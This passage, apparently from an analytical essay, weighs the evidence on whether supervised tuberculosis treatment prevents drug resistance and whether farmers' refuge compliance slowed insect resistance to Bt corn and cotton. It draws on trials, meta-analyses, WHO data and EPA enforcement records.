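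*The effect of directly observed therapy* (Weis, Slocum and colleagues, 1994) compared two periods in Tarrant County, Texas. Most patients took their drugs unsupervised from 1980 to 1986, and health workers watched most patients take them from then until 1992. Acquired resistance, which a patient's bacteria develop during treatment, fell from 14% to 2%, and relapses fell from 21% to 6%. Homelessness and injection drug use rose over the same years, so the improvement probably did not come from patients being easier to treat.

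Resistance in people who had never had treatment also fell, from 13% to 7%. Directly observed therapy cannot remove resistance that patients have before they start treatment, so either it had reduced the spread of resistant strains in the county or something else was lowering resistance at the same time. A before-and-after study cannot show which.

New York has the same problem, because the city also improved infection control in hospitals, reduced crowding in homeless shelters and screened people in jails. *High rates of multidrug-resistant and rifampicin-resistant tuberculosis among re-treatment cases* cites a large outbreak in the city as strong evidence that some resistant strains spread easily. Better ventilation and isolation would have slowed such an outbreak even if patients had kept missing doses.

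### What the randomised trials found

A randomised trial can separate the effect of observation from the effects of the rest of a programme, because both groups get the same drugs, laboratories and clinics. Cochrane's *Directly observing people with TB take their drugs*, a 2015 review by Karumbi and Garner, covered 11 trials with 5,662 people. Six trials compared DOT with self-treatment in people ill with tuberculosis. The others compared different kinds of observer or studied preventive treatment.

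The review reports risk ratios, the chance of an outcome with DOT divided by the chance without it. The ratio was 1.08 for cure (95% confidence interval 0.91 to 1.27, five trials, 1,645 people) and 1.07 for completing treatment (0.96 to 1.19, six trials, 1,839 people). If 60 of every 100 self-treated patients were cured, a ratio of 1.08 would mean 65 cured with DOT, with an interval of 55 to 76. The trials therefore do not show a benefit, but they do not rule out a useful one. Cure rates in the self-treatment groups were only 41% to 67%, so there was plenty of room for improvement.

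The results varied with how often self-treated patients saw a health worker:

| Clinic visits by self-treated patients | Risk ratio for cure with DOT (95% confidence interval) | Trials | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 1.15 (1.06 to 1.25) | 2 | 900 |
| Every two weeks | 0.96 (0.83 to 1.12) | 1 | 497 |
| Weekly | 0.90 (0.68 to 1.21) | 2 | 248 |

With so few trials in each row, the pattern may be due to chance or to other differences between the countries. But regular contact could plausibly help patients more than having someone watch them swallow their tablets. Cure rates were also similar whether patients took their tablets in front of a relative or a community health worker, and whether they did so at home or at a clinic.

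### Why the programmes and the trials disagree

If the American programmes worked mainly through parts other than observation, that would explain much of the disagreement. Pasipanodya and Gumbo suggest that DOTS brought money, expertise, a reliable drug supply and more support for patients, all of which would improve results even without observation. A trial gives these benefits to both groups, so they cannot cause a difference between the groups.

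Observation also works only if patients keep coming. In a trial in Pakistan, health workers watched some patients take their drugs at a clinic six days a week. About 32% of the observed patients and 33% of the self-treated ones defaulted, which meant missing at least two months of doses in total. Daily visits take time and cost patients fares and wages, so they may drive some away while helping others. Tanzania's programme decided that daily clinic visits for six months were not feasible for patients or the health system. *Patient-centred tuberculosis treatment delivery under programmatic conditions in Tanzania* (Egwaga, Mkopi and colleagues, 2009) describes how the programme instead let patients choose a supporter to watch them take their drugs at home.

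Non-randomised studies usually favour DOT more than randomised trials do. *Does directly observed therapy improve tuberculosis treatment?* describes a review in which eight observational studies favoured DOT and four randomised trials showed no convincing advantage. Patients who can attend for daily observation may differ from those who cannot, and that alone could produce a difference in outcomes. The bias can also work against DOT. San Francisco's programme required DOT for patients considered likely to miss doses, so the observed group started with worse prospects.

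DOT could still have helped in New York, despite the trial results. A city with many homeless patients and little follow-up may have had more to gain from it than a trial site where self-treated patients saw a nurse every week. New York before its campaign was probably closer to the top row of the Cochrane table, or above it. The city's recovery is good evidence that a well-funded tuberculosis programme works, but much weaker evidence for DOT, the most expensive part of the programme.

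### Resistance as an outcome

Cure and treatment completion are imperfect measures of resistance, because a patient can finish the course with bacteria that have become resistant or abandon it while the bacteria are still susceptible. Pasipanodya and Gumbo therefore looked at laboratory results in five randomised trials and five observational studies, which included 8,774 patients on DOT and 3,708 who took their drugs unsupervised.

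Treatment failure, usually defined as bacteria still present in the fifth month or later, occurred in 1.5% of observed patients and 1.7% of self-treated ones. Relapse rates were 3.7% in observed patients and 2.3% in self-treated ones, with wide, overlapping confidence intervals. Rates of acquired resistance were 1.5% in observed patients (95% confidence interval 0.2% to 9.0%) and 0.9% in self-treated ones (0.4% to 2.3%).

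The resistance figures come from only two studies, with 415 observed and 532 self-treated patients. A randomised trial in India found more acquired resistance with DOT, while the San Francisco study found less. If 1% of self-treated patients acquire resistance and DOT halves that, a trial would need about 4,700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The meta-analysis therefore gives no reason to think that DOT prevents resistance, but it could easily have missed a worthwhile effect.

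DOT seemed to reduce defaulting, with pooled rates of 8.8% for observed patients and 19.4% for the others, but most of that gap came from one large observational study in Thailand. In the four randomised trials that reported defaulting, the pooled rates were 16.3% with DOT and 18.2% without it.

### Watching by phone

Digital monitoring could reduce the cost of daily visits. Patients can film themselves taking their tablets, or keep them in a pillbox that records each opening. With 99DOTS, removing each dose from the pack reveals a phone number for the patient to call. Only the video shows the patient taking a tablet, since a patient can open a box or make a call without swallowing anything.

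Mohamed, Zary and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of digital adherence technologies on treatment outcomes*, pooled 76 studies with 86,586 participants, from a search that ran to March 2024. In randomised trials, the odds of successful treatment were 1.14 times as high with digital monitoring as with standard care (95% confidence interval 0.99 to 1.30). That would raise a success rate of 80% to 82%. Smartphone apps did better, with an odds ratio of 2.17, but this estimate came from only three trials and had a wide interval (1.07 to 4.4). The 99DOTS system did not improve short-term results. Video observation greatly increased completion among people taking preventive treatment for an infection that had not yet made them ill, although only two studies measured this.

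Standard care in many of these studies was some form of DOT, so a small difference does not necessarily mean that digital methods failed. A method that works as well as daily visits and costs patients less would be worth having. Patients were generally more satisfied with digital methods, and in the trials they reported more side effects, perhaps because reporting was easier. Mohamed and colleagues also looked for studies that measured new drug resistance, but their main findings concern treatment success, completion and side effects, so the evidence that digital monitoring protects against resistance is still indirect.

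### Do missed doses cause the resistance?

If missed doses caused little of the resistance, even perfect observation would not prevent much of it. A trial cannot ethically assign patients to miss their tablets, so Srivastava, Pasipanodya and colleagues (2011), in *Multidrug-resistant tuberculosis not due to noncompliance but to between-patient pharmacokinetic variability*, tested whether missed doses cause resistance in a hollow-fibre system, which exposes bacteria to drug concentrations that rise and fall as they would in a patient. According to CPTR (2014), an initiative that supports new tools for developing tuberculosis drugs, researchers had used the system for about ten years to choose doses and combinations.

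Srivastava and colleagues treated tuberculosis bacteria with standard drugs for 28 to 56 days and skipped from 0% to 100% of the doses. In some runs, they added resistant bacteria at 0.5% of the starting population. Treatment failed only when they skipped at least 60% of doses. Even then, bacteria resistant to isoniazid or rifampicin never reached 1% of the population, and skipping more doses did not raise their share.

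The drugs' half-lives may explain part of this. Isoniazid and rifampicin both leave the blood within about a day, and the tuberculosis bacterium takes roughly a day to divide, so a missed dose leaves little time for one drug to act alone on growing bacteria. The long-lasting HIV drug efavirenz can act alone for much longer.

How many doses a patient can safely miss depends on the schedule. aidsmap's *Poor adherence not enough to cause development of MDR-TB* reports that treatment on five days a week, which many programmes used, amounts to 71% of daily doses and was well within the safe range. With treatment only three times a week, almost any missed dose led to failure. A programme that chose the three-day schedule to make observation easier would have left its patients able to miss far fewer doses.

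Srivastava and colleagues proposed that resistance comes from differences in how patients absorb and clear the drugs. A patient who clears isoniazid unusually fast may be relying mostly on rifampicin, even when taking every tablet. In a computer simulation of 10,000 patients in Cape Town, about 1% developed multidrug-resistant tuberculosis within eight weeks despite perfect adherence. That looks high, because in Pasipanodya and Gumbo's two studies only about 1% of patients acquired resistance to any of the main drugs, let alone to both isoniazid and rifampicin. The meta-analysis and the simulation also share authors, so their support for the same view is not fully independent.

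Other work makes the mechanism plausible. *Tuberculosis drugs’ distribution and emergence of resistance in patient’s lung lesions* studied people whose treatment had failed and who needed part of a lung removed. Drug levels were in the normal range in their blood but much lower inside their lung cavities. An observer can confirm that a patient swallowed a tablet, but not that the drug reached the bacteria in the cavities. The article also cites a pooled analysis in which poor adherence remained a significant risk factor for treatment failure, along with cavities, low body weight and HIV.

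*Proceedings from the CIHLMU 5th Infectious Diseases Symposium 2016* describes the theory that missed doses cause resistance as "increasingly replaced" by one based on drug levels, but still lists poor adherence as a likely contributor. The laboratory work does not seem to rule out that contribution either. Srivastava and colleagues showed that missed doses alone were not enough to produce multidrug resistance in their apparatus, a weaker claim than the one in their title. The apparatus had no immune system or lung cavities, and it ran for weeks instead of months. Missed doses could still do harm in a patient who already has low levels of one drug, a combination the hollow-fibre experiments did not test. In an accompanying editorial, Véronique Dartois treated the result as a starting point for animal studies and suggested that checking patients' drug levels might be as important as checking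 adherence.

### Caught from others

Many patients with resistant tuberculosis caught a strain that was already resistant, rather than developing resistance during treatment. Doctors once thought most resistance developed during treatment, because it is much more common in people who have been treated before. *High rates of multidrug-resistant and rifampicin-resistant tuberculosis among re-treatment cases* reports WHO's estimates that in 2015, 3.9% of new patients and 21% of previously treated patients had strains resistant to rifampicin or to both main drugs.

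But new patients greatly outnumber previously treated ones. If 900 of 1,000 patients are new and 100 have been treated before, then at the 2015 rates about 35 of the new patients and 21 of the previously treated ones would have resistant strains, so 63% of the resistant cases would be in people who had never taken the drugs. Colijn and colleagues' estimates of resistance arising before treatment are far too low to explain the 3.9% rate among new patients, so nearly all of those with resistant strains must have caught them from someone else.

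Some of the 21 probably caught their resistant strains from other people as well. A person who catches a resistant strain and receives the standard drugs will often fail treatment and then be recorded as a "previously treated" case. Other patients recover and are later infected again. Pasipanodya and Gumbo cite South African research in which up to 77% of recurrent tuberculosis came from new infection rather than relapse. Previous treatment is therefore weak evidence that a patient missed doses.

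*Of tuberculosis and non-tuberculous mycobacterial infections* cites genetic studies in which multidrug-resistant strains spread mainly through transmission in many countries with a lot of tuberculosis. *Bridging the Gap Between Treatment and Accountability*, a 2026 study in rural South Africa, takes the same view of the district it covers, but its evidence is less direct because it had no genetic data from local patients.

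Lapses in treatment do harm even when a high share of resistant cases come from transmission. Suppose each person with a resistant strain passes it, on average, to 0.8 others who fall ill. One acquired case then leads to 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …, or five cases in all. Four of the five people caught the strain from someone else, but preventing the first case would have prevented the other four. If the average is 1 or more, the strain can keep spreading indefinitely. Better adherence among patients with susceptible tuberculosis would then prevent new resistant strains from arising but would not eliminate this one. To eliminate it, a programme has to find people who already have the strain and give them drugs that work.

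### Lapses by programmes

Programmes often fail to do this. According to WHO's latest annual figures, summarised in *WHO report* (Smith, 2026), an estimated 370,000 people developed rifampicin-resistant tuberculosis in 2025, and 155,333 (42%) started treatment for it. Treatment succeeded in about 70% of those who had started in 2023. If that rate holds, only about 29% of people with resistant tuberculosis are treated successfully (0.42 × 0.70).

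By the same arithmetic, raising the success rate from 70% to 80% through better adherence would increase the total to about 34%. Raising the share who start treatment from 42% to 79% would increase it to 55%; 79% is the share of all tuberculosis cases that health services diagnosed and reported in 2025. The gain could be smaller, because some of the newly reached patients might be harder to treat. But far more of these patients go without successful treatment because of low coverage than because of poor adherence.

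Diagnosis is one of the bottlenecks. Only 59% of people newly diagnosed in 2025 had a WHO-recommended rapid test as their first test. WHO (2025) notes that laboratories can test for drug resistance only after they have confirmed that the bacteria are present, and in some countries doctors diagnose many patients from symptoms and X-rays alone. A patient with an undetected multidrug-resistant strain may then get the standard four drugs, of which at most pyrazinamide and ethambutol still work. Even if an observer watches him take every tablet, the strain may become resistant to those two as well.

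A shortage of one drug can have a similar effect, as it can in HIV treatment. Tanzania's switch to combination pills for the full six months guards against this, but it does not help if the pills are of poor quality or the clinic has none.

Private care is harder for a programme to correct. In many countries, patients first go to private doctors or pharmacies, which may choose their own drugs and doses and may not report the case. The gap between estimated and reported tuberculosis cases, about 2.2 million in 2025, includes both undiagnosed people and those whose doctors did not report them. A programme cannot send an observer to a patient it does not know about. Even known patients drop out of the records. UNRIC's *The European Region misses 1 in 5 TB cases* (2026) reports that 22% of people who started treatment in the European Union and the European Economic Area had no recorded evaluation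 after one year. Some may have recovered or died, so the figure is not a rate of missed treatment.

Despite these gaps, the estimated share of first-time patients with resistant tuberculosis fell from 4.7% in 2015 to 3.2% in 2024, though the uncertainty ranges overlap (ContagionLive, 2025). Funding may become a larger problem. International donor funding fell by 14% in 2025, and Shetty (2026), in *Global Tuberculosis Burden Declining, But Five Years Behind Schedule*, reports that total funding was 30% of the annual target for 2027. WHO officials saw no clear harm to diagnosis or treatment in the 2025 data but warned that continued cuts could undo recent progress.

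### Bedaquiline

Bedaquiline, in use since 2012, has made rifampicin-resistant tuberculosis much easier to treat. Many patients now take it with pretomanid, linezolid and a fourth drug for six months. In 2025, 42% of people treated for rifampicin-resistant tuberculosis received six-month courses, up from 18% a year earlier.

Missed treatment may be more dangerous with this combination than with the older one. *Prevalence and Outcomes of Primary Bedaquiline Resistance* (Beckwith, Brust and colleagues, 2026) gives bedaquiline's terminal half-life as more than five months, while its partner drugs leave the body within days. If a patient stops early, the remaining bedaquiline takes at least ten months to fall to a quarter of its level, and for much of that time it may be the only drug acting on the surviving bacteria. In South Africa, about 15% of bedaquiline patients stop treatment for more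 than two months or never start it, and in the Western Cape province the figure was 26% in 2021. The trials in the Cochrane review ran between 1995 and 2008, before doctors had bedaquiline, so they cannot show whether observation would help protect it from resistance.

Resistance to bedaquiline has begun to spread from person to person. Beckwith and colleagues studied 146 adults in the Western Cape whose bacteria resisted bedaquiline before their current treatment or within its first month. Of these, 81 (55%) had no record of taking the drug and had presumably caught a resistant strain. In an earlier South African study, covering 2015 to 2019, the share was 7.9%.

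The 55% may be somewhat too high. Records can miss earlier treatment, and *Bedaquiline and linezolid resistance in people with rifampicin-resistant tuberculosis* lists past use of clofazimine, another tuberculosis drug, as a risk factor for bedaquiline resistance. Of the 81 patients, 21 had previously had rifampicin-resistant tuberculosis, so some may have taken clofazimine. Excluding all 21 still leaves 60 of 146 patients, or 41%, with no recorded history of bedaquiline use or rifampicin-resistant disease. Because the other 65 patients had taken bedaquiline before, Beckwith and colleagues classed their resistance as acquired, but some of them could have caught a resistant strain later.

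Slow testing then puts more drugs at risk of resistance. Results for bedaquiline often arrive only after two months of treatment, and until then patients with resistant strains usually take the standard combination. In the Western Cape group, 39% of those tested were also resistant to levofloxacin, one of the four drugs in South Africa's six-month course. A patient with resistance to both would have at most two fully effective drugs, even when following the prescription exactly. Of the 80 patients whose treatment had a recorded outcome, 28 had died.

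Bedaquiline resistance is still uncommon in most places where researchers have measured it. *Bedaquiline and linezolid resistance in people with rifampicin-resistant tuberculosis* estimates that 6% of people with rifampicin-resistant disease worldwide have it, ranging from 2% in China to 19% in Moldova. *Bedaquiline Resistance in Drug-Resistant Tuberculosis in South Africa* pools 28 studies published up to July 2024 and also finds 6%, but a 2023 survey in the Western Cape found 10.1%. These numbers are uncertain because many countries can hardly test for resistance. *Treatment outcomes of extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis in Europe* calls the supply of such tests inadequate worldwide, so resistant strains could be spreading undetected.

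## Bt crops and the farmers who did not plant refuges

A refuge should be easier to check than a swallowed tablet because it stands in a field all summer, but estimates of how many American farmers planted theirs properly range from about half to more than nine in ten. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in who counted and what they counted. The harm from a missing refuge also varies, and for some insects even a full refuge would have delayed resistance by only a few years.

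### The rule and its enforcement

Farmers in the United States began growing Bt corn (maize) in 1996. *Bt. Corn Insect Resistance Management Announced for 2000 Growing Season* (2000), from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), required growers to plant a refuge of at least 20% non-Bt corn, or 50% in cotton-growing areas, where one caterpillar species feeds on both crops. The registrations that EPA renewed in 2001 also required the refuge to be within half a mile of the Bt corn, so that moths from the two could mate. For Bt corn that kills rootworms, beetles whose larvae eat corn roots, the refuge had to be in the same field or next to it.

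EPA regulates the Bt protein in the plant as a pesticide, which gives it authority over the companies that sell the seed but no direct authority over how farmers plant it. EPA's *Terms and Conditions for Bt Corn Registrations* (2010) therefore imposed requirements on the companies. Each had to make growers sign a contract to plant the refuge, teach them the rules, pay an outside firm to survey them, and visit some of their farms. If a grower was significantly out of compliance two years in a row, the company could not sell that grower its Bt corn the next year.

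The companies were policing their own customers. *Complacency on the Farm* (Jaffe 2009), a report for the American consumer group CSPI, drew on the companies' reports to EPA, which the group had obtained through a freedom of information request. Between 2003 and 2007, company representatives recorded 541 significant violations, but the companies reported cutting off only three growers. They said that all the others had corrected their violations by the following year. That may be true, but the companies chose which farms to visit and inspected them themselves. They also kept their definition of "significant" secret so that growers could not deliberately stay just below the threshold.

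The 2010 terms were stricter. Outside assessors had to make the first visits, and companies had to search their sales records for growers who had bought Bt seed but little or no refuge seed. The terms also cut off any grower with two significant violations within five years, even in nonconsecutive years. But they still included no financial penalty, according to AgroPages, a farming news site.

### How many farmers complied

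In the industry's telephone survey for 2003, 92% of growers met the refuge size requirement and 93% met the distance requirement. The survey counted each requirement separately, so a farmer with a large enough refuge in the wrong place still passed on size. It also covered only farms with at least 200 acres of corn. In government data for 2002, which included smaller farms in ten Midwestern states, 21% of Bt growers missed the size requirement alone.

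Buttel, Merrill and colleagues (2005) used a fuller measure in *Bt Corn Farmer Compliance With Insect Resistance Management Requirements*. In spring 2002 they sent questionnaires to 2,000 corn growers in each of Minnesota and Wisconsin, asking how many acres of each kind of corn they had planted in 2001 and how they had laid out their fields. They then used the answers to work out who had complied. Only 60% to 75% of Bt growers met all the requirements. The paper's exact figures are inconsistent, with 62% for Minnesota in the text but 75% in a table. Fewer than half of the farmers replied, and those who didn't may have been less careful about refuges.

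By 2008, the industry's own survey gave lower figures. Jaffe combined its results for three types of Bt corn and found that 74% of growers met the size requirement and 73% met the distance requirement. Jaffe multiplied the 27% who failed on distance by the country's 49 million acres of Bt corn to get 13.23 million acres out of compliance. This figure estimates all the Bt corn on farms that broke the distance requirement, assuming those farms were of average size. The area of missing refuge was much smaller, because even if those farms had planted only Bt corn, they would have needed about 2.6 million acres of refuge (20% of 13.23 million).

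But more than 27% of growers probably broke at least one requirement, because some would have failed only on size and others only on distance. If the two failures were independent, only 54% of growers met both requirements (0.74 × 0.73). *Field-Evolved Resistance to Bt Maize by Western Corn Rootworm* (Gassmann, Petzold-Maxwell and colleagues, 2011) gives a similar figure, 50% of the Bt maize in the Midwest.

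It is harder to say how much compliance really fell. The share of corn-borer growers who met the size requirement dropped from 89% to 80% in 2007, but the industry switched from telephone to internet surveys that year, and farmers may admit noncompliance more readily online than by phone. The companies' farm visits also found a decline, from 94% of corn-borer growers in 2005 to 86% in 2008, so at least part of the drop was probably real.

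Most growers who broke the rule seem to have planted some refuge. Buttel and colleagues found that 8% of Bt growers in Minnesota and 10% in Wisconsin had planted only Bt corn. The University of Illinois' *Growing numbers of corn farmers ignoring refuge requirement* describes a later poll at farm meetings, in which 75% to 80% of growers planned to comply and 5% to 10% planned no refuge. These farmers were stating their plans in front of the university's crop specialists, so actual compliance may have been lower.

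EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Needs Better Data, Plans and Tools to Manage Insect Resistance* (2016) found that compliance with refuge requirements averaged 75% from 2011 to 2014, based on industry reports that EPA did not verify. EPA and the industry said compliance was rising because more growers were buying seed with the refuge already mixed in, but that is little evidence of whether growers who still had to plant a separate block were doing so. Unglesbee's *How to Save Bt* (2020) reports that, according to industry surveys, between 11% and 46% of those growers did not plant the block from 2011 to 2016.

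Spain seems to have done better. The European Food Safety Authority's *Assessment of the 2021 post‐market environmental monitoring report* gives 97.6% compliance among surveyed Spanish growers of Bt maize. Some counted as compliant without planting a refuge, because the rule exempts anyone with less than five hectares of Bt maize.

### What a smaller refuge does

The harm these lapses did depends on how many insects with a single resistance copy survive on the crop. Suppose again that one gene copy in a thousand confers resistance and insects mate at random, and that Bt plants kill every fully susceptible insect. With a 20% refuge, 200 of every 1,000 resistance copies start out in the refuge, and all of them survive. If resistance is recessive, the 800 on Bt plants survive only in insects with a second resistance copy, which is about one case in a thousand, so about 0.8 of them survive, for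 a total of 200.8. Of every 1,000 susceptible copies, about 200 survive, all in the refuge. Resistance therefore grows by a factor of 200.8/200, or 1.004, in one generation.

If the dose is too low, some insects with a single resistance copy also survive. If 30% of them do, about 240 of the 800 copies on Bt plants survive instead of 0.8, and resistance grows by a factor of 2.2. The table compares a 20% refuge with a 5% one and gives the time until resistance copies make up 10% of the total.

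| | 20% refuge | 5% refuge |
|---|---|---|
| Recessive resistance: growth per generation | 1.004 | 1.019 |
| Recessive resistance: generations to reach 10% | about 250 | about 57 |
| 30% of single-copy insects survive: growth per generation | 2.2 | 6.6 |
| 30% of single-copy insects survive: generations to reach 10% | 6 | 3 |

A high dose leaves a wide margin for noncompliance. A district whose refuges shrink from 20% to 5% loses nearly 200 generations of protection but still has 57. With a low dose, the same lapse lets resistance multiply nearly sevenfold in a single generation. Compliance therefore matters most when the dose is low, although in this example full compliance adds only three generations of protection.

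The effect of one farmer's lapse also depends on how far the insects travel. Suppose three-quarters of the farms in a district plant a 20% refuge and the rest plant none, for an average of 15%. If the insects mix freely across the district, the growth factor at the low dose rises from 2.2 to 2.7. If they never leave the farm where they hatched, the compliant farms stay at 2.2, but on the others only insects with a resistance copy survive. Nearly all of those carry one resistance copy and one susceptible copy, so after one generation half the copies on those farms confer resistance.

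Neighbours' fields of ordinary corn also supplied susceptible insects. In 2005, Bt varieties made up 35% of US corn, so a grower without a refuge often had ordinary corn nearby. The Bt share rose to 57% by 2008 and, according to the Inspector General, was 80% in 2015. The same rate of non-compliance therefore became more dangerous as Bt corn spread.

### Rootworm in Iowa

The western corn rootworm was the first beetle to evolve resistance to a Bt crop in the field. Corn containing Cry3Bb1, a Bt protein that kills rootworm larvae, went on sale in 2003. In 2009, farmers in Iowa reported that fields of this corn were leaning over because larvae had eaten the roots. Gassmann and colleagues collected beetles from four such fields and from five fields without the problem, then raised their offspring on Bt and ordinary corn in the laboratory. After correcting for deaths on ordinary corn, they found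 that 52% of larvae from the problem fields survived on Cry3Bb1 corn, compared with 17% from the other fields. Survival on corn with a different Bt protein was 11% in both groups, so the larvae from the problem fields were not simply hardier.

All four problem fields had grown Cry3Bb1 maize for at least three years in a row, and larvae survived better the longer their field had grown it. Gassmann and colleagues suggest insufficient refuges as a possible cause because compliance was poor across the Midwest, but they did not ask these farmers whether they had planted refuges.

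*Resistance to Bt Maize by Western Corn Rootworm* (Gassmann, 2021) describes several other causes of resistance. A crop is high-dose if it makes 25 times the Bt protein needed to kill a susceptible insect, or if it kills 99.99% of susceptible insects. No Bt corn on the market has reached that level against rootworm. Most tests of resistant strains also found that resistance was not recessive. In strains from the field, insects with one copy of a resistance gene had survival rates 8% to 73% of the way from those of susceptible insects to those of fully resistant ones.

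The beetles also travel only about 40 metres a day, and new females often mate near the plant where they emerged, so a block of ordinary maize at the edge of a large field would have supplied few mates to beetles in the middle. Many farmers grew maize in the same field year after year, which exposed each generation to the same protein.

Resistance was also common before the crop arrived. Gassmann cites an analysis of laboratory experiments that estimated the starting frequency of resistance copies at 5% to 20%, rather than one in a thousand. If we start the example at 5% and let 30% of single-copy insects survive, resistance copies pass half of the total in the fourth generation with a 20% refuge and in the second with a 5% refuge. The rootworm has one generation a year, so a fully compliant farmer would have had at most four good years, and a farmer with a 5% refuge about two. The real process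 was somewhat slower, partly because Bt corn does not kill every susceptible rootworm. But the example suggests that missing refuges made resistance appear some years earlier and were not the reason it appeared.

The same farmers also had to manage the European corn borer, a moth, and in 2008 their compliance on refuge size was only slightly higher for corn-borer corn (78%) than for rootworm corn (74%). Yet corn borer numbers in Illinois fell to historic lows, and the first case of resistance making a Bt crop less effective against the borer came only in 2018, in Canada. One difference is that Bt corn delivers a high dose against the corn borer. Other differences between the insects may have helped too, since resistance genes were rarer in several moth pests than in rootworm. Still, such different results at similar levels of compliance suggest that the dose mattered more than compliance.

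EPA's system was also slow to respond. The Inspector General found that the seed companies had not reported the Iowa resistance. EPA staff and an academic expert told the investigators that the companies had denied the researchers' findings. The company concerned also resisted drawing up a plan to contain the resistant insects, and accepted that they were resistant only after the growing season had passed. Researchers and farmers had no direct way to report resistance to EPA, so the agency relied on companies with money at stake.

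Resistance spread quickly after that. Shrestha, Dunbar and colleagues collected rootworms in 2013 and 2014 from four kinds of maize field, including fields where farmers had rotated crops, and found that every population they tested was resistant to Cry3Bb1 (*Effects of field history on resistance to Bt maize*, 2018). Farmers with damaged fields had switched to corn that combined Cry3Bb1 with a second protein. Cry3Bb1 no longer worked well in those fields, so the second protein did most of the killing, much as one drug does in functional monotherapy. Gassmann reports resistance to the second protein in Iowa fields from 2013, and by 2017 some populations resisted all the Bt proteins on sale for rootworm. A farmer who planted the full refuge every year could still have helped to select for resistance to the second protein.

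### Stem borers in South Africa and pink bollworm in India

EFSA concludes that poor refuge compliance contributed to several cases of Bt resistance in moths. South Africa and India are the most cited examples, but they differ in what we can learn from them about refuges.

South Africa required refuges for Bt maize, but many farmers did not plant them in the early years. Gassmann and colleagues cite a first report, from 2007, of resistance in a stem borer, a moth whose caterpillars tunnel into maize stalks. Later breeding experiments suggested that this resistance was dominant, so one copy of the gene was enough for survival. In the earlier example, a dominant resistance gene would become about five times as common in each generation even with a full 20% refuge. The missing refuges probably made the resistance worse, but the stem borer might well have become resistant even with them, as rootworm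 did.

India provides clearer evidence that missing refuges contribute to resistance. The pink bollworm feeds almost exclusively on cotton, so other crops could not shelter susceptible insects as they did for the cotton bollworm in northern China. Indian rules called for a refuge of ordinary cotton, but few farmers planted one, and by 2011 researchers had reported field populations resistant to the protein in the first Bt cotton. Gassmann lists Bt cotton as a high-dose crop against this insect. According to the theory, when a high-dose crop is grown with almost no refuge, resistance is mostly due to non-compliance.

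Even so, the dose in Indian fields may have been less reliable than the general description suggests. Indian farmers mostly grew hybrid Bt cotton, and some seeds in a hybrid's bolls lack the Bt protein. A caterpillar that eats a mixture of seeds can receive a lower dose, which would help insects with one copy of a resistance gene survive. Many farmers may also have grown unofficial seed of uncertain quality. The Indian experience supports the case for refuges, but we cannot tell from it how long resistance would have taken to develop if every farmer had planted one.

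### The refuge in the bag

Some seed companies mix a small share of ordinary seed into each bag of Bt seed, so the refuge plants come up scattered through the field. Farmers call this "refuge in the bag", and it means they no longer decide whether to plant a refuge. EPA's *Insect Resistance Management for Bt Plant-Incorporated Protectants* describes compliance with these mixtures as assured, because any farmer who plants the seed also plants a refuge.

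The mixture has another advantage for rootworm. Beetles from ordinary plants emerge within a few steps of any that survived on Bt plants, so the two are much more likely to mate than if the ordinary plants were in a distant block. Gassmann recommends mixtures for this reason.

The drawback is that larvae can crawl between plants. A susceptible larva that hatches on an ordinary plant and moves to a Bt plant may die there, so the refuge produces fewer susceptible adults than its share of the seed would suggest. A larva can also feed on an ordinary plant until it is larger and harder to kill, then move to a Bt plant. If it carries one copy of the resistance gene, it may survive a dose that would have killed it soon after hatching. In the table, this moves an insect from the recessive rows towards the rows where 30% of single-copy insects survive. The harm is greater for a high-dose crop than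 for rootworm corn, which never delivered a high dose.

Caterpillars that feed on the ears face a similar problem even if they stay on one plant. Pollen from Bt plants fertilises nearby refuge plants, so many of their kernels contain Bt protein. Kansas State University's *EPA proposes changes to address Bt resistance in corn ear pests* explains that this exposes the insects to doses too low to kill them. A scientific panel advising EPA recommended against selling seed mixtures in the South, because ear-feeding caterpillars are more common there and are also exposed to Bt proteins in cotton.

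Whether a mixture is better than a block therefore depends on the insect and on how many farmers would plant the block. The Texas entomologist Pat Porter told AgroPages that blocks delay resistance longer than mixtures in computer models, but that compliance with blocks is very low. If so, a mixture that every buyer plants may delay resistance longer than a block that many farmers leave out. In other modelling, mixtures delayed resistance about as long as blocks, or longer, for rootworm, corn borer and corn earworm.

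EPA's early estimates show that a crop's durability also depends on the Bt proteins in the seed. The University of Illinois reports that the agency expected insects to develop resistance to the first commercial seed mixture, which contained 10% ordinary seed, in a little over 11 years. It rated another product, with several Bt proteins and only 5% ordinary seed, as 1.5 times as durable as a single-protein crop with a separate refuge. That estimate relied on each protein killing insects that survived the others, which a protein cannot do where insects already resist it.

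Farmers also cared how much ordinary seed a mixture contained. At the Illinois meetings, about 80% of growers said they would plant a mixture with 2% to 5% ordinary seed, but only 53% would accept 6% to 10%. So although a mixture ensures that anyone who plants it also plants a refuge, a company that adds more refuge seed may lose customers to one that adds less.

### The rules today

The EPA's current refuge requirements depend on how many Bt proteins a crop contains and where it grows. Crops called pyramids, which contain two or more proteins against the same pest, need smaller refuges, based on the same reasoning as combination therapy.

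| Type of Bt corn | Refuge in the Corn Belt | Refuge in cotton-growing areas |
|---|---|---|
| One protein against caterpillars | 20% block | 50% block |
| Pyramid against caterpillars | 5% block or seed mixture | 20% block, even with a seed mixture |
| One protein against rootworm | 20% block or 10% seed mixture | The same |
| Pyramid against rootworm | 5% block or seed mixture | The same |

The distance requirements for blocks have not changed. For cotton in the Southeast, EPA counts wild plants and other crops as a natural refuge, so growers don't have to plant one.

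The seed companies are still responsible for enforcement. A first violation brings a warning letter, more advice and another visit the next season. After a second in a row, the grower can lose access to that company's seed. In 2020, EPA proposed an immediate two-year ban for Cotton Belt growers who went one year without the required refuge. Companies would also have had to visit every farm that bought corn requiring a block refuge, and the share of ordinary seed in mixtures would have doubled from 5% to 10%. EPA (2021) published a revised plan that it expected to finalize in 2022, but its current guidance still describes the two-year procedure and a 5% mixture for pyramids.

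For rootworm, EPA has moved away from relying on refuges alone. The *Framework to Delay Corn Rootworm Resistance* requires companies to promote crop rotation, pyramids and ordinary corn with soil insecticide, and to investigate unexpected damage. If tests confirm resistance, the company must work with the affected grower to treat fields within half a mile. These requirements apply to the companies, so a farmer who ignores the advice on rotation breaks no EPA rule. When the framework came out, the entomologist Bruce Tabashnik said it had "no apparent consequences" for anyone who did not follow the practices (DTN, *Rootworm Rules Update*, 2016).

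Rotation is more useful against rootworm than a slightly larger refuge. The larvae depend on maize, so a year of soybeans removes them from the field. Beetles from neighbouring fields then recolonise it, which dilutes resistance if they are still susceptible but reintroduces it if they are resistant.

### Compliant farms that plant too much

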